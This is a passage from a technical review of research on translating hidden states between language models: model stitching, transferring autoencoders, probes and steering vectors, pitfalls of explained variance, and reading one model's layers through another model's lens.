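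Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the stitched result. That doesn't fully explain the result, since every stitched loss in the table is higher than either model's loss alone. They also sent the larger models' states through the smaller model and back, which raised the loss by 4.7% for Pythia, 1.4% for GPT-2 and 13% for Gemma. The states therefore keep most of the information their own model uses, even after passing through fewer dimensions.

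A stitched model can have a low loss without behaving like the receiver. *Linear operators between language model families*, a self-published Hugging Face repository that has not been peer reviewed, notes that a strong source model can give the stitched model a lower loss than the receiver's own. The translated states would then differ from the receiver's, even though the difference is useful. The repository therefore also reports the KL divergence from the receiver's output and how often the top tokens agree.

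### Moving autoencoders, probes and steering vectors

A translator can also let researchers use tools built for one model in another. Chen and colleagues applied the smaller model's sparse autoencoder to the larger model by translating the larger model's hidden state into the smaller model's space, running the autoencoder, and translating the result back. Each of these steps can introduce errors.

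In the Gemma pair, the autoencoder left 21% of the variance unexplained in its original model and 42% in the larger one. The unexplained share rose from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 17% to 52% for Pythia. Replacing the larger model's state with the reconstruction raised that model's loss by 0.85 nats for Gemma, 0.96 for GPT-2 and 2.16 for Pythia. The transferred autoencoders were more useful as a starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, they reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than autoencoders trained from scratch.

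Probes transferred better. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on Pythia-70M's hidden states and applied them to states translated from Pythia-160M. Averaged over eight yes/no classification datasets, these probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on Pythia-160M. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features also beat probes that used random features on most datasets, but they did poorly on the code and language datasets until the researchers retrained them.

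Steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its output, provide a causal test. Chen and colleagues computed one for each of 20 European languages from the difference between a Gemma model's average hidden states on that language and on English. They then measured how often adding the vector made the model answer 163 English prompts in the target language. The table shows some results for vectors computed in the same model and for vectors translated from the other model.

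| Target language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

German survives translation almost completely in both directions, while Greek is nearly lost when translated to the larger model. Languages that are more common in the translator's training text tended to transfer better, plausibly because the translator was fitted on too few examples of the rarer languages to learn their hidden-state directions.

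For French, the 9B model's own vector worked in only 9% of cases, while the translated one worked in 69%. Chen and colleagues summarize transfer by dividing the translated vector's success rate by that of the model's own vector and capping the ratio at 1, so they count this case as perfect transfer. This score can therefore overstate the quality of the translation when the receiving model's own vector is poor.

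Steering towards answer formats, such as all capital letters, gave weaker results in the instruction-tuned Gemma models. Chen and colleagues suspect that the translator handled the chat markers badly because OpenWebText does not contain them. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* also reports that concept steering vectors can control a second model's behaviour after a linear map transfers them from the first.

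### Which features survive

Chen and colleagues also scored individual autoencoder features, using a measure close to a logit lens across models. Each feature has an activation, its strength in a given state, and a direction that it contributes to the reconstructed state. Multiplying the direction by the unembedding matrix gives a weight for every token. This is the logit lens applied to a single direction, without the normalization.

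Let $v^A_{i,w}$ be the weight of token $w$ for feature $i$ in the smaller model. To get $v^B_{i,w}$, the researchers translate the direction into the larger model and multiply it by that model's unembedding matrix. If the feature's activations at position $t$ are $f^A_i(t)$ and $f^B_i(t)$, and the next token in the text is $w_{t+1}$, the attribution correlation is

$$\rho_i=\mathrm{Corr}_t\Big(f^A_i(t)\,v^A_{i,w_{t+1}},\; f^B_i(t)\,v^B_{i,w_{t+1}}\Big).$$

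Each product estimates how much the feature directly raises the next token's logit. For example, if the next token is "Paris" and a feature has activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 for that token, it contributes 1 to the logit. If the transferred feature has activation 4 and weight 0.25, it contributes the same amount. The correlation is high when the two contributions rise and fall together across the text.

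The measure differs from a translated reading because the larger model's activation comes from its own state, not from a translated state of the smaller model. The correlation also uses only the weight of the actual next token at each position, so it can miss other tokens that the translated direction wrongly promotes. It tests whether a feature keeps its role, but not whether a lens would give the same list of words for a whole state.

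To see which features transfer, Chen and colleagues separated those that respond to sentence structure from those that respond to meaning. They had a language model write five new versions of each sentence, with the same grammar but unrelated content. They called a feature structural if it activated on the original and all five rewrites, and semantic otherwise. One structural feature responded to nouns after "the", and one semantic feature responded to geometric concepts.

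In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly steadily, while some semantic features transferred very well and others badly. The Pythia and Gemma pairs showed a somewhat similar pattern. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Structural features are active more often and account for more variance, so capturing them reduces the squared error more. Larger models may also use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings that the smaller model lacks. The classification is noisy. For example, a feature for the word "But" counts as structural if all the rewrites keep that word.

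A few features kept a recognizable function after transfer. One feature in GPT-2 small helped switch off an attention head, a unit that moves information between positions, by making the head attend more to the start of the text. In GPT-2 medium, the transferred feature did the same to one head, but it also helped activate another by reducing that head's attention to the start. A feature can therefore keep its function after transfer and have an additional effect in the new model.

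The published version of *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen et al., 2025) describes the small and large models' representation spaces as "highly similar". The evidence supports this more for frequent structures and common languages than for semantic features in general.

*SharedSAE* (2026) suggests that a feature can have the same meaning in two models but promote partly different words. The researchers fitted one dictionary of features to four language models, and 88 of 90 features received the same concept label in all four. They then pushed each model's hidden states along 280 candidate feature directions and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched features. Lists from the logit lens overlapped somewhat more, at 0.27. Comparing top tokens is a strict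 test because two models could express the same concept through different words or spellings.

### Explained variance and the current token

Raw $R^2$ can be high even if the translator passes on nothing the source model computed from the rest of the text. At each position, both models have just received the same token, and its identity accounts for much of the variation in their hidden states. A translator could therefore explain a large share of the variance by learning only which receiver state usually goes with each token, such as "Paris" or "the".

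A lens would be seriously flawed if its translator passed on only the current token. The prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" both end in "is", so the translator would return the receiver's typical state for "is" each time, and the lens would show the same words for both prompts.

The Hugging Face repository compares each translator with a regression that uses only the current token, which shows how much the source state adds. For example, if the token alone explains 70% of the variance, and the token together with the source state explains 85%, the source state adds 15 percentage points, or half of what the token leaves unexplained. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) reports an $R^2$ of 0.84 between the hidden states of Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-410M, which is hard to interpret without such a comparison. The same study found that applying a similar projection to the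 larger model's weights destroyed their function, so closely related states do not imply interchangeable weights.

A few very large coordinates can also distort similarity scores. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compares Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads text in both directions. In the middle layers, CKA was only 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained models but 0.81 to 0.82 for untrained copies with random weights. Nearest-neighbour overlap was higher for the trained models (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06), which is the more plausible order. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to large coordinates that dominate CKA in trained models.

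### Differences between families and directions

The repository compares six models from different families, using one linear map in each direction for every pair. It first normalizes each layer to a common mean and scale, then each map applies the same matrix to all layers. The table shows the resulting $R^2$, with source models in rows and receivers in columns.

| Source | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-1B | Pythia-1.4B | GPT-2 |
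|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | – | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.29 | – | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.19 | 0.55 | – | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.39 | – | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.18 | – | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 | – |

The maps clearly capture something the models learned in training, because controls with random weights scored at most 0.18. But the scores depend heavily on which model's states are being predicted. Maps from every other model predict Qwen's states fairly well, but no map predicts OLMo's states well. The score is 0.53 from OLMo to Qwen and 0.21 from Qwen to OLMo. The repository describes translation between Qwen and GPT-2 as nearly symmetric, which is fair for that pair but not for the whole table.

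A low score doesn't necessarily mean that two models share little, because the receiver's largest coordinates may be hard to predict. The unusually high scores between Mistral and Pythia have no known explanation. The scores come from layers paired by relative depth, and according to the repository, choosing layers with CKA would give higher scores.

Using one matrix for all layers reduces accuracy somewhat. From Qwen to GPT-2, a single matrix explains 0.44 of the variance, compared with 0.56 for separate matrices. Separate matrices would therefore be better for a lens that reads one layer at a time.

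The measured effect of source model size depends on how the source states are compressed. The repository compressed them to 768 dimensions before fitting some of its maps, and with this compression the score fell from 0.58 to 0.55 as the Qwen source grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. However, 768 dimensions keep 98.6% of the smaller model's variance and only 75.7% of the larger one's. When the compression kept 85% of the variance in every model, the score rose with size, from 0.51 to 0.57.

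### Why rotations score badly

In the repository's tests, a rotation explained 0.22 of the variance and an unrestricted linear map explained 0.46. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, found a much larger gap. They fitted maps from five source models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to four smaller receivers. Each example was the last token of a question from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, or GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

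Ridge regression gave an average $R^2$ of 0.34 on TruthfulQA and 0.26 on GSM8K at three quarters of both models' depth. On TruthfulQA, the score was about 0.50 averaged over all the layer combinations tested, and 0.62 to 0.68 with the best combination for each pair. All the prompts ended in "Answer:", so the identity of the current token could not inflate these scores. Rotations scored −0.56 and −1.29, worse than ridge regression fitted to shuffled pairs.

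Part of this failure comes from how $R^2$ treats uncertain predictions. Suppose a rotated source coordinate and the matching receiver coordinate have the same average and spread and a correlation of $r$. Using the source value unchanged gives

$$R^2=1-(2-2r)=2r-1,$$

while first multiplying it by $r$ gives $r^2$. At a correlation of 0.4, the scores are −0.20 and 0.16. Ridge regression can shrink uncertain predictions in this way, but a rotation always keeps their full length. The rotations in this study also did not correct for the difference between the models' average states. Their negative scores therefore do not prove that the models arrange their states at incompatible angles.

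A rotation can even work well in a causal test. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between language models that had each learned a single language. It then took the English model's state for a country, rotated it into the German model and checked whether the German model's prediction moved towards that country's capital. It did in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for the German model's own state for the country and about 50% for random vectors. The rotation therefore achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement over random vectors that the German model's own state did. For each language, the paper reports the layer that best separated the rotation from the controls, so the figure somewhat favours the rotation.

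### Text unlike the training text

A translator fitted on one kind of text may fail on another. The repository's translators were fitted on OpenWebText, where one reached an $R^2$ of 0.44. Without refitting, that translator scored 0.39 on Wikipedia, 0.37 on the Pile (a large mixed collection of text), and only 0.17 on code.

Armstrong and colleagues report a much larger drop. For each of their 20 pairs, they fitted one map on 200 TruthfulQA questions and another on 200 GSM8K questions, then applied each to the other set. The average $R^2$ fell to −3.83 when they used the TruthfulQA map on GSM8K and to −1.73 in the other direction. No pair had a positive $R^2$. They conclude that the two kinds of reasoning occupy geometrically orthogonal parts of the hidden-state space.

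A simpler explanation for much of the drop could be a constant error in the translated states. If a translator reproduced all the differences between states but shifted every coordinate by two standard deviations, its $R^2$ would be −3. A map fitted only on general questions has no information about the average state for maths problems, so it could easily make such an error. With only 200 examples and thousands of dimensions, it would also have learned little about directions that hardly vary in its training set. Subtracting their respective averages from the translated and real states in each domain before computing $R^2$ would test whether a constant error explains the drop.

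Either way, the training text should resemble the text under study, as Armstrong and colleagues advise. A constant error matters for a lens because it would favour the same tokens in every reading.

### Translated states inside the receiver

The strongest causal result comes from replacing the output of one induction head in GPT-2. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model repeat what followed it. In the repository's experiment, a linear map predicted this head's output from Qwen's activations, and the prediction replaced the real output. It recovered 98.1% of the head's effect, compared with 8.8% when the source model had random weights. A linear map can therefore carry enough information for one well-understood function, but the output of one head is much simpler than a whole hidden state.

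Cárdenas Piepereit used a small neural network to translate whole states between separately trained models, and tested it on 20 questions it had not seen. For Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, the translated state's nearest neighbour among the receiving model's states belonged to the right question 45 to 50% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. From Qwen to FLAN-T5, the result was exactly 5%.

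Cárdenas Piepereit then ran a causal test, giving the receiver only the prompt "Answer:", replacing the state of its last token with a translated state and letting the model write 25 tokens. A trial counted as a success if the representation of the generated text was closer to the original question than to the other 19. From Qwen to Phi-3, 23.3% of 30 trials succeeded, and none did when the inserted state came from the wrong question. The corrected p-value was 0.047. Neither pair with Mistral as the receiver had any successes, although their translated states had matched the right question about as often as those sent to Phi-3.

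Even the positive result is fragile, because the 30 trials came from ten questions with three random seeds each, so the seven successes may involve only three or four questions. The text was usually related to the question but did not answer it. For example, "What is the square of 9?" led to a calculation about the area of a triangle. Some information about the general subject had survived translation, but apparently not the details needed for the answer.

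Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct a small model's mistakes with a larger model's translated states. They selected questions that the larger model had answered correctly and the smaller one had not, and mixed the two states:

$$h_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{receiver}}+\alpha\,h_{\text{translated}}.$$

On average, this corrected 25.2% of the mistakes on TruthfulQA and 25.5% on GSM8K. These rates are optimistic because they use the best of 128 combinations of layers and mixing strengths for each pair. The test also left out questions the smaller model already got right, so it could not detect any new mistakes.

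On GSM8K, a mixing strength of $\alpha=0.25$ was nearly always best, and from 0.8 upwards the average correction rate was zero. A translated state could help the receiver but could not replace its own state. Explained variance did not predict which pairs would do well (correlation −0.07), though the pairs had such similar $R^2$ values that even a real relationship would be hard to detect.

### A close fit that failed

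*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) gives the clearest example of a translator that fits well but still fails. Zhang and Xin scaled the receiver's states to length 1, then fitted a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 16 of Pythia-410M. Compared with the real states, the translated states had an $R^2$ of 0.88 and an average cosine similarity of 0.97. Zhang and Xin then inserted the translated states into Pythia-410M while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

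| State used in Pythia-410M | Answers containing the correct word or phrase |
|---|---:|
| Its own state | 8.8% |
| Its own state plus a very small translated vector | 9.3% |
| A mixture with $\alpha=0.3$ | 4.9% |
| Translated state, corrected for length | 0.76% |
| Translated state, uncorrected | 0.25% |
| Translated state from the wrong question | 0.59% |
| Random vector of normal length | 0% |

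The small gain in the second row was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The uncorrected translated states had an average length of about 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the receiver's own, but correcting this barely helped, so length explains only a little of the failure. Reinserting the receiver's own states gave exactly the original score, so the insertion method did not cause the failure.

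A cosine similarity of 0.97 also leaves more room for error than it seems to. If two vectors of equal length have this similarity, the distance between them is

$$\sqrt{2-2(0.97)}\approx0.24$$

times their length. When the current token or a few large coordinates make up most of a state, an error of nearly a quarter of its length could wipe out the smaller differences that the answer depends on. Later layers may then amplify the error, and each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next.

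This result is compatible with the better stitching losses in the Pythia family. A rise from 3.14 to 3.99 nats cuts the typical probability of each correct token by a factor of 2.3, and an answer can require several correct tokens in a row. The questions were also hard for the receiver, which got fewer than one in ten right on its own. With scores this close to zero, the test can't show whether a translated state from the right question worked better than one from the wrong question.

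*Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026) cites work by Zhang and Xin and by Cárdenas Piepereit as evidence that geometric alignment does not ensure that one model can use another's states. Even within a single model, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the direction that best predicted a property of a text differed from the one that best changed the model's output. Steering the output worked better along directions closer to the difference between the average states of the two groups of texts being compared.

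Reading a translated state with a lens requires less accuracy than inserting it into the receiver. The lens's final normalization removes any overall error in length, and no further layers can amplify the remaining errors. A state that fails as a replacement could therefore still give a sensible reading, as long as its errors do not lie along the directions that separate the relevant tokens.

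## Reading one model's layer with another model's lens

In a translated reading, a source model's hidden state goes through a translator and then through the receiver's lens. No published study appears to have used this combination to compare two models layer by layer, so the procedure below is a proposal.

Reading one model's layer with another model's lens is useful mainly because both models' states go through the same lens, so the lens's bias affects both readings. Any difference between the readings must then come from the states or the translator.

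### The procedure

To read a source model A with the lens of a receiver B, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Choose a layer $\ell$ of A and a layer $m$ of B, and fit a translator between them on ordinary text that does not include the prompts under study.
2. Run A on a prompt and record its hidden state $h^A_\ell$ at the last token.
3. Translate the state into B's coordinates.
4. Apply B's lens for layer $m$.
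5. Keep the words that are single tokens in both models, record their total probability, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
6. Repeat the steps for A's other layers, with a separate translator for each.

Any information about the prompt must reach the reading through A's state, because B doesn't process the prompt in this procedure. The translator and the lens can still add associations they learned from other text. The researcher runs B on the prompt separately, only to get B's own-lens reading for comparison.

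B should be a model whose own lens gives sensible words. Belrose and colleagues note that the logit lens and the tuned lens mainly suit models that normalize the hidden state before each part of a layer processes it. Most current language models do this, but some older ones normalize after each part instead, so they would be poor choices for B.

Even models from different families can share many words. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found 13,369 words among the 40,000 most frequent in English that are single tokens in Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3. They counted only lower-case dictionary words of more than three letters and left out very common words such as "with". They compared the form of each token that includes the preceding space, because tokenizers usually treat a word in the middle of a sentence differently from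 the same letters at the start of a text. Two models alone can share far more tokens. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Comm*, a method for passing information between models, paired 109,566 tokens between Qwen3 and Llama 3.2.

When the procedure moves to the next source layer, the receiver layer can move with it or stay fixed. If it moves, B's lens changes too, so a jump between two readings could come from the lens rather than from A. If it stays fixed, the translator has to map some of A's layers to a very different stage of B's processing, where it will probably fit worse. Running the procedure both ways would show which changes in the readings depend on this choice.

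The results also need a common depth scale. *reward-lens* (2026) presents software for studying reward models, which score responses instead of writing them. It calls the usual way of comparing language models ad hoc, since researchers pair layers by relative depth and then look at the plots. The software reduces each layer to one number, the difference between the layer's scores for a preferred and a rejected response. It then interpolates both models' values onto the same depth scale and correlates the two curves.

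A translated reading could use the difference between two words' logits, such as "Paris" minus "London", in the same way. This difference does not depend on which other words the models share. However, a high correlation would be weak evidence on its own, because two curves that rise towards the output will correlate even if they rise for different reasons.

### Three forms of the translated reading

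The first form translates the state to a matching middle layer of B and then applies B's tuned lens or J-lens for that layer. With a translator made of a matrix $T_{\ell\to m}$ and a constant vector $c$, the translated state is

$$z=T_{\ell\to m}\,h^A_\ell+c.$$

The reading with the tuned lens is

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U^B\,\mathrm{norm}_B(A^B_m z+b^B_m)\big),$$

and the reading with the J-lens is

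$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U^B\,\mathrm{norm}_B(J^B_m z)\big).$$

The second form translates the state straight to B's last layer, $L$, where it needs no further correction:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U^B\,\mathrm{norm}_B(T_{\ell\to L}\,h^A_\ell+c)\big).$$

The third form leaves the source state where it is and moves B's unembedding matrix into A's coordinates instead. Multiplying the two matrices in advance gives a pulled-back lens, which applies directly to A's states:

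$$s=\big(W_U^B\,T_{\ell\to L}\big)\,h^A_\ell.$$

Each row of $W_U^B T_{\ell\to L}$ belongs to one of B's words but has as many numbers as A is wide.

Without normalization and the constant $c$, the pulled-back lens gives exactly the same scores as translation to the last layer, because the order in which the matrices are multiplied out does not matter:

$$W_U^B\big(T_{\ell\to L}\,h^A_\ell\big)=\big(W_U^B\,T_{\ell\to L}\big)h^A_\ell.$$

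The constant is easy to restore by adding $W_U^B c$ to the scores.

Normalization changes the scores but usually not their order. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the common RMS normalization as

$$\mathrm{norm}(z)=\frac{\Gamma z}{r(z)},$$

where $\Gamma$ multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and $r(z)$ is the root mean square of the coordinates of $z$. The learned numbers can become part of the unembedding matrix. What remains is division by $r(z)$, a positive number that is the same for every word. It makes the distribution sharper or flatter without changing which word comes first.

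Some models use layer normalization, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Murphy and Brostow include this step in the unembedding matrix too, since it is linear. If the normalization adds its own constant vector, each word's score needs another fixed term. To recover the exact probabilities, the researcher must calculate $r$ from the translated state, since a translator that stretches some directions changes the state's length.

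The pulled-back lens is convenient when a researcher wants to follow a few words through many texts, because it needs only the rows for those words. For 1,000 words and a source model of width 2,048, the matrix has about 2 million entries, compared with about 100 million for a full vocabulary of 50,000. Translating the whole state is more useful when the researcher also wants to check how closely the translation matches B's real states.

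Reading through a middle layer with the J-lens is also linear, with $J^B_m T_{\ell\to m}$ in place of $T_{\ell\to L}$. The two matrices will generally differ because they come from different fits. A translator to B's last layer learns to predict B's final states, so it can learn to turn "France" into "Paris", much as a tuned lens can. A translator to a matching middle layer should be less likely to do this, and the J-lens may then show "France" itself. The middle-layer route therefore seems better for finding unstated steps, and the direct route for estimating an answer. No experiment has compared the two routes across models.

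### A worked example

Suppose B has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three words. Its unembedding matrix has the rows (2, 0) for "cat", (1, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 1) for "car". The source state is (0, 1), and the example ignores normalization.

Applying B's rows to this state without translation gives scores of 0 for "cat" and 1 each for "dog" and "car". The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. These probabilities are meaningless, even though they look like a normal reading, because the state and the rows use different coordinates.

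Now suppose a researcher has fitted a translator on other text, and it sends $(x,y)$ to $(y,-x)$. Its matrix is

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

$T$ maps the source state to (1, 0). B's rows then give scores of 2, 1 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Multiplying B's rows by $T$ produces the pulled-back lens, which gives the same scores when applied to the original state.

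| Word | B's row | Pulled-back row | Untranslated reading | Translated reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| cat | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| dog | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| car | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0.42 | 0.04 |

With RMS normalization, $r$ would be about 0.71 for the translated state. Dividing the scores by $r$ gives probabilities of about 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. The ranking of the words stays the same, but "cat" leads by more.

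The result depends on the translator. Rotating the state in the opposite direction would give (−1, 0), and the reading would be 84% "car". Both translators preserve lengths and angles, so we can't tell from this one reading which is right. We can only tell by comparing how well they fit other pairs of states.

### Comparing the three readings

A translated reading is easier to interpret next to the readings that each model's own lens gives for the same prompt. For example, if A's own rows equaled the pulled-back rows in the table, A's own lens would also give "cat" 71%. This agreement would support the translator, but the translated reading would add nothing to what A's own lens already shows.

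The next table lists the possible patterns. The explanations are inferences from how lenses and translators work, and no study has tested them as a set.

| Source's own lens | Translated reading | Receiver's own lens | Explanations that remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | cat | Both models represent "cat" and the translator preserves it. Alternatively, "cat" is simply a common word in all such readings. |
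| cat | cat | dog | The translator carries content from A that B lacks at this layer. B may represent "cat" earlier or later. |
| dog | cat | cat | A represents "cat", but its own lens misreads the state. Alternatively, the translator or B's lens supplies the word B would usually favour. |
| cat | dog | cat | The translator lost or changed the content, perhaps because the prompt differs from its training text or the layers do not match. |
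| cat | dog | car | The models may differ, and at least one lens or the translator may also be failing. |

A translated reading that matches A's answer and not B's is the most useful pattern for checking a translator. The translator was trained to reproduce B's states, so an error towards B's usual answer is more likely than one towards A's. Prompts on which the two models give different answers are therefore more informative than prompts on which they agree.

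The case in which A's own lens gives "dog" and both other readings give "cat" is the easiest to over-interpret. A researcher would hope to see this pattern for BLOOM, but a translator that added B's predictions would also produce it. Only an intervention on the "cat" content inside A could help determine whether "cat" came from A or from the translator.

Agreement also needs a baseline, since readings for unrelated prompts can share common words. A researcher could compare A's translated reading for one prompt with B's reading for another. If they overlap as much as the two models' readings for the same prompt, the match provides little information about the prompt.

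### A larger model that describes a smaller one's states

The closest published method to a translated reading is *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). It takes a hidden state from one run of a model and inserts it into another run, which can use a different prompt and a different model. The remaining layers process the inserted state, and the text they generate serves as a description of it.

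In one experiment, the second prompt listed three names with short descriptions and ended with the placeholder "x". The researchers replaced the state at "x" with one from the last token of another name, so that the model would describe that name. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna-13B's states after layers 1 and 2 produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. The states after layers 4 and 5 produced descriptions of royal titles, and the state after layer 6 produced a description of Diana herself. The model seemed to combine more of the name's tokens with each layer.

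The framework includes lenses as a special case. If the state goes into the last layer, no layers remain to process it, and the second prompt makes no difference. The output is then

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U f(h)\big),$$

where $f$ can be a map between models of different widths. With the unembedding matrix of a second model, this is the reading by direct translation to the last layer, apart from the normalization. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore had a general formula that covers a translated reading, but their main experiments between models let the receiver continue its computation.

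Those experiments used two pairs of related models, Vicuna 7B with 13B and Pythia 6.9B with 12B. The researchers fitted affine maps between the layers of the smaller and the larger model, then inserted the translated states into a prompt that repeats random tokens. This prompt makes the receiver more likely to repeat whatever token the inserted state indicates. They measured how often the top token matched the original top prediction. The best combinations of layers had match rates of about 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia.

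Layers at similar depths matched best, and inserting the state into an early layer of the larger model was the most effective. This result reflects the larger model's computation as much as the translator, because most of the larger model's layers still run after an early insertion. The final token might not have been readable from the translated state itself.

For next-token prediction, *Patchscopes* used 10,000 text samples to fit its maps and 2,000 to test them. Chen and colleagues used far more data for their translators, so a larger sample might have improved the *Patchscopes* maps. On the other hand, the reported peaks are the best results from many layer combinations.

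The larger Vicuna model also used the smaller model's states to describe people and places. The researchers took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and compared the generated descriptions with Wikipedia's. Given states from the 7B model's early layers, the 13B model generally wrote descriptions closer to Wikipedia's than the 7B model did. With Pythia, the smaller model was better at the task than the larger one, and sending its states to the larger model helped less.

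A better description does not prove that the smaller model's state contained more, because the remaining layers can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. If a state contains only enough to identify Diana, a larger model may add her dates and her marriage from its own knowledge. The method does prevent the rest of the original prompt from influencing the description.

A test within GPT-J shows how large this contribution could be. The researchers inserted the hidden state for a country's name into a prompt that asked for the country's currency. The correct currency appeared in the next 20 tokens in 51% of cases, while a linear probe on the same states identified it in 18%. The remaining layers may have retrieved the currency from the country's name. The comparison also favours the insertion method, because the researchers counted a case as correct if any choice of target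 layer worked.

The second prompt can also cause errors. When the researchers inserted states for "Paris Hilton" from layer 7 onwards, Vicuna-13B began to describe "x" as a placeholder for a variable. The early layers had already processed the real "x", and later tokens could still use that information. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results depend heavily on the model, the prompt and the point of insertion.

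Reading a translated state with a fixed lens uses neither a second prompt nor the receiver's remaining layers. The receiver therefore can't retrieve a fact over several layers and add it to the reading, though the translator or the lens can still add associations. The output is a list of tokens rather than a sentence. *Patchscopes* shows that translated states can be informative within a model family. It does not show whether a lens alone could read them, whether the method works between families, or how such readings compare with readings from each model's own lens.

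### States mapped to labelled concepts

*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend et al., 2025) also interprets one model through another, but with labelled concepts instead of vocabulary words. Its reference space, called a Concept Atlas, consists of the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. An automated method had already given the features short descriptions, such as "Chess-related terminology and figures". No single token expresses such a concept, so a vocabulary lens could show it only indirectly.

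The researchers ran a million text sequences through Gemma and through models from the GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama families. For each sequence, they recorded the highest value that each feature or neuron reached at any position. They fitted a map on half the sequences and tested it on the other half. Taking the highest value avoids the problem of different tokenizers, but the result describes a whole passage rather than one token.

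Puri and colleagues' map mostly works in the opposite direction from a translated reading. A researcher chooses a concept in the atlas and uses the map to find the matching neurons or direction in the other model. To test this, they ranked the test sequences by how strongly each matched the translated concept and compared the ranking with the original feature's activations, averaging the results over 100 random features.

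With a Procrustes rotation, a sequence that activated the feature ranked above one that did not in 81 to 86% of cases, depending on the model and layer. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.36 to 0.49, compared with 0.046 for a random order. With linear regression, average precision was only 0.13 to 0.23.

The difference was larger when the researchers tried to find known neurons in layer 19 of Llama 3.1. They tested 454 neurons with tested descriptions. The score was the average of 1 divided by the correct neuron's rank, so 1 means the correct neuron always came first. Rotation scored 0.97 and linear regression 0.03, close to the random score of 0.015. Linear regression did better with 10,000 training sequences than with larger sets, which suggests a lack of data was not its main problem.

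These results seem to contradict the tests in which rotations explained much less variance than linear regression, but the studies measured different things. Explained variance penalizes every error in a predicted value, while the tests here only compare the directions of vectors and rank the results. Regression weights also depend on which other features are present, so they may describe individual neurons poorly even if their combined prediction is good. A translated reading must have the correct direction and proportions accurate enough to give sensible probabilities, so neither result alone shows which map would suit it best.

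Puri and colleagues also used the translated concepts to steer generated text. They tried ten concepts on 32 prompts each and had a language model judge whether the text expressed the concept. The score is the share of the possible improvement over unsteered text, so 100 means every text expressed the concept. Steering several layers of Llama together scored 85, compared with 1.6 for random directions. The score uses the best steering strength for each concept, but the gap is too large for this choice to explain much of it. So some translated directions affect the other model's output in the intended way.

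The study included five layers of Llama, from layer 3 to layer 30, but it compared how well each layer matched the atlas, not what each layer represented for a particular prompt. Average precision in the instruction-tuned version varied between 0.38 and 0.49 without rising steadily. A layer-by-layer reading would require translating the state at a single position and listing its strongest concepts, and any wrong labels in the atlas would carry over into the results.

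### J-lens readings passed between models

J-Comm reverses the order of the steps. It reads the source state with the source's own J-lens, sends the resulting words and scores to the receiver, and uses them to build a new vector there. Wang and colleagues use it to let one model help another solve a problem. It needs no fitted translator because token names connect the two models.

At each step, the method takes the source state at a middle layer and scales it to length 1. It then calculates the dot product with every token's J-lens vector, also scaled to length 1, and keeps the 32 tokens with the highest values. In the receiver, it looks up the J-lens vectors for the same tokens and finds a vector $d$ that would give similar values:

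$$\min_d\ \lVert B^R d-c\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

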